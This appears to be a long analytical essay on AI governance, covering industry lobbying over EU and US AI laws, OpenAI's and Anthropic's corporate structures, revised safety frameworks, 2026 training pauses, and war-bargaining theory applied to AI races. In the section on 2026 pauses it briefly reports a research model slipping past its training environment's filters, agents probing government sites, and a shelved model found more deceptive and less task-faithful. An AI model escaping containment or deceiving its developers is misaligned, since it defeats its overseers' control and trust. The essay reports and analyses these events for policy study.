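| Measure | Earlier version | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Parliament wanted duties to reduce risks for all foundation models | Heavier duties for only the most powerful models; later delays to other rules |
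| California SB 1047 (2024) | New state agency, and power to sue before any harm | Legislators removed the agency and narrowed the power; the governor vetoed the bill |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Independent audits from 2030 | Became law without the audits |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models; fines of up to $30 million | Became law without the ban; fines of up to $3 million |
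| Federal preemption (2025) | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |

How much companies appear to have shaped the European Union's AI Act depends heavily on which version of the law is used as the baseline. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules specific to general-purpose models. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that such systems, including its own GPT-3, should not automatically count as high-risk, according to documents that Time published the following year. The European Parliament then proposed duties for every developer of a foundation model, a large model on which others build products.

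France, Germany and Italy resisted the EU AI Act's proposed rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, helped Mistral. In interviews with Wei and colleagues, two experts independently mentioned him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. The final law puts light duties on most developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. OpenAI avoided the classification it had objected to, and Mistral got some exemptions for open-source models, but both companies also got obligations that the Commission had not originally proposed.

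The delays came later and affected a different part of the law, the rules for high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November, the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. In 2026, Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay.

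Another reason the Commission gave was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. Industry has some influence over that too, because companies help write the standards. One expert had suggested to Wei and colleagues in 2024 that some companies might be deliberately slowing the standards bodies down, though no other interviewee raised this.

In the United States, most AI regulation has come from state legislatures. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, and after they made many of the changes, it wrote that the bill's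 benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, backed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size without considering how people would use them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not make them liable for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had made certain commitments to the federal government or the EU.

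New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Technology companies and trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 before signing it that December. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version but also called for national rules.

The latest state law, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Illinois had also considered SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it.

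Many companies would prefer one national law to separate state laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it too, while Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times. The Senate removed the ban from the bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state-level AI regulations, but that overstates it, because a president cannot repeal a state's laws. Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national override in November 2026.

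This record fits the prediction that companies first resist rules and then try to shape them, but a weaker law doesn't prove capture. Early drafts often contain mistakes, and the companies may have been right about some of them. Audits could help show whether they were, because California dropped the idea and Illinois adopted it. After 2028, it should become clear whether audits catch problems that developers missed and what they cost.

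### Are warnings of catastrophe a way to shut out rivals?

Some critics accuse AI companies of wanting strict rules so that smaller rivals cannot compete. Andreessen made the best-known version of this accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who call for regulation because it would protect them from start-ups and open-source software. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

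The usual reply to Andreessen is that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, is an academic. Both signed a statement that year comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Their sincerity does not refute Andreessen's charge, because his story already allows for sincere Baptists. The charge depends more on whether the rules that companies support would shut anyone out.

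The recent state laws would make it only slightly harder for new companies to compete. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a point Amodei made about SB 53 in his reply to Sacks. If complying cost $10 million a year, a company that had just crossed the threshold would pay 2 percent of its revenue, and smaller companies would pay nothing. The cost of training a frontier model is a far bigger obstacle. One economist told Wei and colleagues that the idea of regulation as a barrier to entry does not apply when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another of their experts argued that AI companies were not yet trying to use rules against competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful, which is no longer true of OpenAI or Anthropic.

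The charge is more plausible for export controls on advanced chips, which Axios found to be one of Anthropic's main lobbying subjects. Anthropic has called for tighter controls, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to compete with it, though there are also national security arguments for them that do not depend on Anthropic's interests. Nvidia, which makes the chips and wants to sell them to China, has lobbied against them. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China in 2025, a year in which Nvidia spent seven times as much on lobbying as the year before. Whether or not lobbying decided the outcome, it went against Anthropic, the company warning of danger.

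People who accuse others of regulatory capture can have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and in Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, and strict rules could reduce the value of those investments. Wei and colleagues question whether such accusations are sincere when they serve the companies making them.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies use safety work to avoid regulation, which is nearly the reverse of Andreessen's criticism. When a company develops its own evaluations and alignment techniques, regulators may come to rely on voluntary standards that the company controls. The history of the bills fits this argument better than Andreessen's, because the companies mostly lobbied for weaker duties, and OpenAI asked California to accept commitments made elsewhere. But Yew and Judge are describing an effect that safety work can have,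 and a technique that helps a company argue against a law can also protect the public.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, has argued that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination, and that this benefits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, those who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms.

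Lawmakers could still behave differently from the public. Europe, for example, delayed its rules on AI in hiring and other everyday uses, while its rules on the most powerful models went ahead on time. The simplest explanation is that far more companies use AI for hiring than train frontier models, so the everyday rules had many more opponents.

### Companies that ask for regulation

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Under Stigler's theory of regulation, a leading firm should want this kind of licensing. But OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 the next year, and in 2025 Altman told senators that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies could release powerful models. If the 2023 request was a plan to shut out rivals, OpenAI gave up on it early. It seems more likely that OpenAI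 found it easy to support regulation in general while nobody was about to pass any. Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much more supportive of regulation in public than in private.

Anthropic is harder to judge because it has supported particular bills and helped pay for a campaign in favour of regulation. SB 53 mostly requires things that Anthropic was already doing, such as publishing a safety framework. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that this kind of support can be self-interested, because a company that gets its existing practices written into law has to change little, while its competitors have to match them. The public also gains if the practices are good. It loses only if a mild law replaces a stronger one that could have passed, and the veto of SB 1047 suggests that a stronger law could not have passed in California.

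Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 itself is more open to criticism. The company wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand, arguing that nobody yet knew enough to write good standards. That concern is reasonable for a new technology, but liability does least to prevent disasters that would cost more than the company could pay. The power to act beforehand was the part of the bill best suited to such disasters, and Anthropic, like every other developer, stood to benefit from weakening it. Whether this would have been capture depends on how well the state would have used that power, which is unknown because the governor vetoed the bill.

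A request for one national law is the hardest to judge without reading the proposed text. Complying with 50 different state laws is a burden, especially for small companies, and a strong national law would protect people in states that have none. But tobacco companies also asked for uniform rules when they wanted to stop towns from passing stricter ones. If a company mainly wants consistency, it should be willing to accept a national law as strict as the strictest state's. A company that wants Congress to cancel the state laws before agreeing on a replacement, as the ten-year ban would have done, is asking for less regulation.

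### Who pays for AI research?

Governments often turn to academics for advice from outside industry, but many academics in the field have ties to AI companies. The figures people quote about these ties are often accurate but easy to misread, because they are percentages of different things.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared big technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of those whose funding could be traced, 52 percent had received money directly from big technology companies. Among those who had also published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 58 percent, or 97 percent when including people who had once worked for such a company or received funding from one as students. The 97 percent therefore counts a summer job years ago the same as a current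 grant. None of these percentages describes all AI researchers, or even all the professors at the four universities, because many did not disclose who had funded them.

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) is the source of several other popular numbers. About 70 percent of people who completed a doctorate in AI in 2020 took jobs in industry, up from 21 percent in 2004. Industry built 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, but that figure covers a small number of very expensive systems, not research in general. At the leading AI conferences, 38 percent of papers in 2020 had at least one author from industry.

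None of these figures shows that money changed anyone's conclusions, but research on tobacco has produced evidence of that kind. In *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence on secondhand smoke. They found that 94 percent of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 13 percent of the others. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference.

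Even a gap that large would not prove that companies had bought the conclusions, because a company can fund researchers who already agree with it, as the former staffer told Wei and colleagues. This funding still affects policy, since the researchers who receive it can publish more and train more students, and officials are more likely to hear from them.

The tobacco study would also be hard to repeat for frontier AI. Barnes and Bero could compare reviews by people with industry ties to 75 reviews by people without them, because anyone with access to a library could review the evidence on smoking. Studying the most capable models often takes computing power that universities cannot afford or access that only the developer can grant. On questions such as how well a company's safety training works, there may be few independent researchers to compare with the company's own.

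## Can an AI company bind itself to the public interest?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried that ordinary companies would handle very capable AI badly, so both companies adopted unusual legal forms, gave people without a financial stake power over their boards, and published rules for when they would stop. These measures restrain a company only if someone who doesn't share its incentives can enforce them, so it matters who can undo each one.

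### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. If a $1 billion stake had grown to $300 billion, the investor would have kept $100 billion. The cap was meant for a future in which AI made a few shareholders extraordinarily rich, and it made no difference to more ordinary returns.

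The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owed their duty to its mission, and most of them could not hold a stake in the company. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". But the directors chose their own successors and could change the terms, subject mainly to oversight by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the caps on investors' returns rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times the investment to more than 600 times within a decade.

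### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day.

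Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, was still on the board.

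The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, later concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and found no dispute over the safety of OpenAI's products. The crisis therefore doesn't show a board choosing safety and investors choosing profit. The staff may also have been right to think the directors had made a mistake, and the directors might have kept more support if they had explained themselves. But the crisis did show the limits of the board's power, because the directors could fire the chief executive but couldn't make anyone work for a replacement.

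### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Investors wanted a simpler structure. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. This is a clear example for critics who say that investors push out any motive but profit.

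Former employees and others objected, and the two attorneys general examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up the profit caps in return for about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough. Microsoft held about 27 percent.

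The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, which is a stricter duty than directors of public benefit corporations normally have. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the conversion took effect, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves.

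The attorneys general were harder to push aside than the board had been in 2023, because they didn't depend on OpenAI's staff or investors and could take the company to court. The foundation kept its control largely because OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to oppose the deal.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects against shareholders' returns, but Delaware law leaves them largely free to decide how. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An outsider harmed by a model can't sue on this ground. Companies can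 also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, started as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had quietly dropped the status by May 2024.

Anthropic added a second device in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove directors, a power that grew in stages. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the trust now elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and the co-founders hold a majority of that vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors.

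The trust's majority is fragile. By Zinner's account, its choice for one of its four seats needs additional approval, so it can fill only three on its own. Another seat fell vacant when a director resigned in May 2026, and it was still vacant in October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board. Although the trust was entitled to choose a majority, for months its choices made up only three of the six directors. Shareholders had chosen the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties.

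The trust's designers explained in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could also amend its rules without the trustees' consent. They called this a failsafe, and planned for the required majority to grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic had still not published the full agreement by early October 2026, when loops complained that outsiders could only guess at its terms. After reading the prospectus published later that month, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Staff allied with a popular chief executive defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and a similar alliance at Anthropic would also have a formal vote.

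Lichtenberg reports that the founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could matter more in ten years than it does now.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trustees have used their power to appoint directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but have no authority over strategy or daily management. Two of the first five trustees, both specialists in AI policy and safety, left within about a year. In October 2026 the four serving trustees were a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like people who would govern a company well, but not like an AI safety body. The trust has never publicly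 fought the founders, so outsiders don't know whether it could win.

### Promises on paper

A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. A company might commit, for instance, not to release a model that can give real help to someone making a biological weapon unless certain protections are in place. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such plans, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set.

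A company can rewrite its own framework, and the leading ones have done so repeatedly.

| Date | Company | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand, days before releasing a model that needed that level of security |
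| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added manipulation of people to the dangers it tests for |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind |

Companies sometimes have good reason to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anyone had seen the models those frameworks were meant to govern, and Google's change made its plan stricter. OpenAI was rewriting its main framework in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI also wrote a separate governance framework because state and European laws require one, and it expects to keep updating that document. Such laws can punish a company for breaking its own rules, but they generally leave it free to change them.

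Anthropic's February 2026 revision is harder to defend as a technical correction. The company's leaders argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Time reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would delay its work if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company with a lead loses less by waiting, so the promise now applies mainly when it is easiest to keep.

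In February 2025, Google rewrote its AI principles and removed its pledges not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made those pledges in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. When the pledges were removed, two Google executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. There are serious arguments for that view. But only Google's staff could enforce the pledges, and by 2025 they no longer had enough leverage to do so.

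*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023 and never withdrew. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. However, the scores depend on what companies disclose, so they may understate the security of companies that have good reason to keep their measures secret.

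Promises that include a number are easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI had already disbanded the team when Fortune reported the following May, citing people familiar with the work, that it had never received anything close to that amount.

### What an outsider found at Anthropic

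METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 with a closer view of the company than public documents allow. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July, as the company claimed. But it attributed the low risk mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. If METR is correct, this finding will become less reassuring as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too.

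METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see this material. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, and wants a law to require them everywhere. Until such a law passes, a company that dislikes its evaluators' findings can stop inviting them.

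Even permanent evaluators might struggle to stop a company. One popular proposal would require a developer to halt work whenever it could not convince outside auditors that a model was safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

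### The pauses of 2026

Both leading American developers stopped some of their work in 2026, and OpenAI did so twice, although the record of revised promises would suggest that companies never stop when it is inconvenient.

In August OpenAI disclosed that it had halted some training for two weeks, its first pause, after a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company introduced automated tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they must pause the run.

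In late September, OpenAI paused for a second time, and it did not train or evaluate its most capable models again until October 1. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to an incident on September 20, when a research model found a gap in the filters around its training environment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. In its November paper *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

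OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its assigned tasks.

Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. In November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable.

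### What did the restraint cost?

OpenAI had selfish reasons to pause. A model that gets out of its training environment can expose the company's secrets or break into other people's systems, and the company would be responsible for either. Condon notes that lawmakers were already pressing AI developers to slow down. A deceptive model that strays from its instructions is also a poor product, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers and OpenAI's reputation as well as the public. OpenAI also had a replacement soon, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

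OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because existing users were straining its capacity. Halting a training run can free chips for paying customers. Nothing shows that this was why OpenAI paused, but it would have made pausing easier.

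Some of OpenAI's precautions are more expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing power for monitoring models during development at 20 percent. That cost lasts as long as the monitoring does, unlike the cost of a short pause.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as damage control, though the company may have given up little. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Others replied that faking a pause would risk exposure by a whistleblower, and that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's training schedule could determine whether the pause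 changed its plans.

The financial cost looks small even if the pause was entirely real. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns nearly $8 billion in six weeks. If the delay eventually costs it a tenth of that, the loss would be about $800 million. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares in November, and the loss would be less than 1 percent of that. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) quotes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the pause to do the company serious harm.

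The public probably gained little time from Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. The group thinks its model slightly understates the effect.

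The 14-day wait could matter more. The same group estimates that, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself. They also measure the benefit to the world, which may be very different from the sacrifice the company makes.

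Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly inadequate for a danger that Amodei himself takes so seriously. Amodei would probably answer that a long wait by one company would mostly hand its lead to others. That describes the competition fairly, but it also implies that Anthropic will not restrain itself alone if it would lose too much ground to competitors.

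### Two ways to read the restraint

Amodei thinks Anthropic's record shows that a company can put its mission before its profits. He writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't. A more cynical reading is that companies hold back only while they lose little by it, and will stop when a rival threatens to overtake them or money runs short.

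The events of 2026 suggest that more than immediate profit affects what these companies do. A company that cared only about next quarter's sales would not have delayed a training run without being forced to. But caution can also be good for business in the long term. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract talented recruits and sometimes customers, which pushes competitors to copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, some of Anthropic's restraint benefits its business, and we can't judge from it how much the company would sacrifice for the public.

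Restraint that costs a company little compared with the harm it prevents proves little about how much the company cares. This follows from the kind of calculation Hart and Zingales do for shareholders. A company that gives up $800 million, after counting any benefit to its reputation, to spare the public $20 billion in expected harm must give other people's losses more than 4 percent of the weight it gives its own. It would make the same choice whether that weight was 5 percent or 100 percent. If it gave up $10 billion instead, the weight would have to be above 50 percent.

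The companies' written policies favour the cynical reading. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to loosen safeguards after a rival's release, and Anthropic's 2026 policy made delay depend on being ahead of its rivals. But the people in charge could still choose to be more careful than the policies require.

To tell the two readings apart, we would need to see a case where restraint loses a company a lot of money. Suppose a finished model fails a safety standard that independent evaluators set in advance, because it endangers people who are not the company's customers. The law allows the company to release the model anyway, but then a rival launches an equally capable one and customers start to leave. If the company held its model back for six months and accepted the losses, it would be hard to maintain that restraint lasts only while it costs little. The cynics would be right about that company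 if it instead decided within weeks that its safeguards were good enough, with no new evidence about the danger.

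## Why do states go to war, and do the same reasons drive a race for AI?

Governments can fear falling behind even more than companies do, because no court or police force protects a weak state from a strong one. Political scientists have studied the effects of this fear mainly by asking why wars happen, and several writers have applied their answers to AI.

### Why a deal should beat fighting

War kills people and destroys wealth whoever wins, so two governments should be better off settling their dispute without fighting. The political scientist Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* what stops them from doing so.

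Suppose states A and B both claim territory worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes it all, A wins with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 10. A can expect 50 from fighting (0.6 × 100 − 10) and B can expect 30, so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a war would. In general, if A's chance of winning is *p* and war costs A and B shares *a* and *b* of the prize, both sides prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p − a* and *p + b*. This range is as wide as the two costs combined, so such a deal exists whenever war is costly, the prize is divisible and leaders don't enjoy gambling.

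Many familiar explanations of war don't solve this puzzle. Greed explains why a state wants territory, and the lack of a world government explains why nobody stops it from attacking, but neither explains why the two sides don't settle. Fearon found two convincing reasons. States may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or unable to believe each other's claims about their strength and resolve.

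### When one side is about to grow stronger

Now suppose that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 next year. A would then accept nothing less than the 80 it could expect from a war, leaving B with at most 20. B can expect 30 from a war today, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a lasting promise from A to take only 60, but nothing would make A keep that promise once it was stronger. This is a commitment problem. In Fearon's account, B fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect A to invade.

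While A is still weak, it can try to buy B off. Suppose the territory yields 10 a year for ten years, and A offers B all of the first year's income. B would get that 10 plus at most 19 from the remaining nine years, for a total of 29, but it expects 30 from fighting. If A's chance of winning instead rose gradually, by five percentage points a year for six years, A could always give up enough of each year's income to make waiting worthwhile for B. A sudden shift in power is therefore more dangerous than a slow one of the same size.

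German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing army would soon let it do as it liked in the Balkans. Russia had reason to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 and did not cause the war by itself, because Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

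### Bluffs, and leaders who don't pay

A deal can also fail because each side is too confident. If A and B both put their own chance of victory at 70 percent, each will demand at least 60 of the 100, and no deal can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, and its rival knows this. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, most Russians underrated Japan's forces. Japan could not correct them, because Russia would not have believed a claim of strength without details, and details of Japan's forces would have helped Russia prepare.

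If leaders reasoned this way, a rival's refusal to back down should sometimes have convinced them that the rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon admits that he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, so plain misjudgement may cause more wars than secrets do.

So far we have treated A and B as if each were one person, but the leaders who choose war rarely bear all of its losses. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli call a leader biased if the leader's share of the gains from a war is larger than the leader's share of what the country has at risk. Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each country 10, and the winner also takes 40 from the loser. On average, each country loses 10 by fighting, so an unbiased leader stays at peace.

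A leader who counts gains at twice the weight of losses wants this war, but will accept a payment of 5 to call it off. The other country would pay up to 10, so peace is still possible if the leader can be trusted to keep it. A leader who counts gains at four times the weight of losses wants at least 12.5, so the countries fight. The same problem arises when an AI company releases a harmful model because other people bear most of the damage. Voters don't always correct it. Jackson and Morelli show that citizens may choose a somewhat aggressive leader because that leader can extract payments from other countries.

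These theories identify dangerous conditions better than they predict wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon describes are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in fighting depends partly on chance.

### Arming for safety

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants anything from the others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet too, Britain saw it as preparation for an invasion.

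Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. In 1903 a British army memo compared what would happen near the border of Persia and Afghanistan if Britain built a railway, if Russia did, or if both did. The memo favoured building, but Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

The dilemma is worst when a state cannot recover from wrongly trusting its rival. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, while supporters thought that would be catastrophic. But the dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars, because, as Fearon notes, two frightened and heavily armed states can still make a deal.

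John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, draws a bleaker conclusion. Mearsheimer (2014) argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* that even peaceful states must seek power at one another's expense, because they have no other reliable protection. A state is safest when it dominates its own region and keeps any other state from dominating another. Mearsheimer (2026) describes this competition over the past 226 years in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* and treats it as a permanent feature of the modern international system. On this view, replacing ambitious leaders with modest ones would change little.

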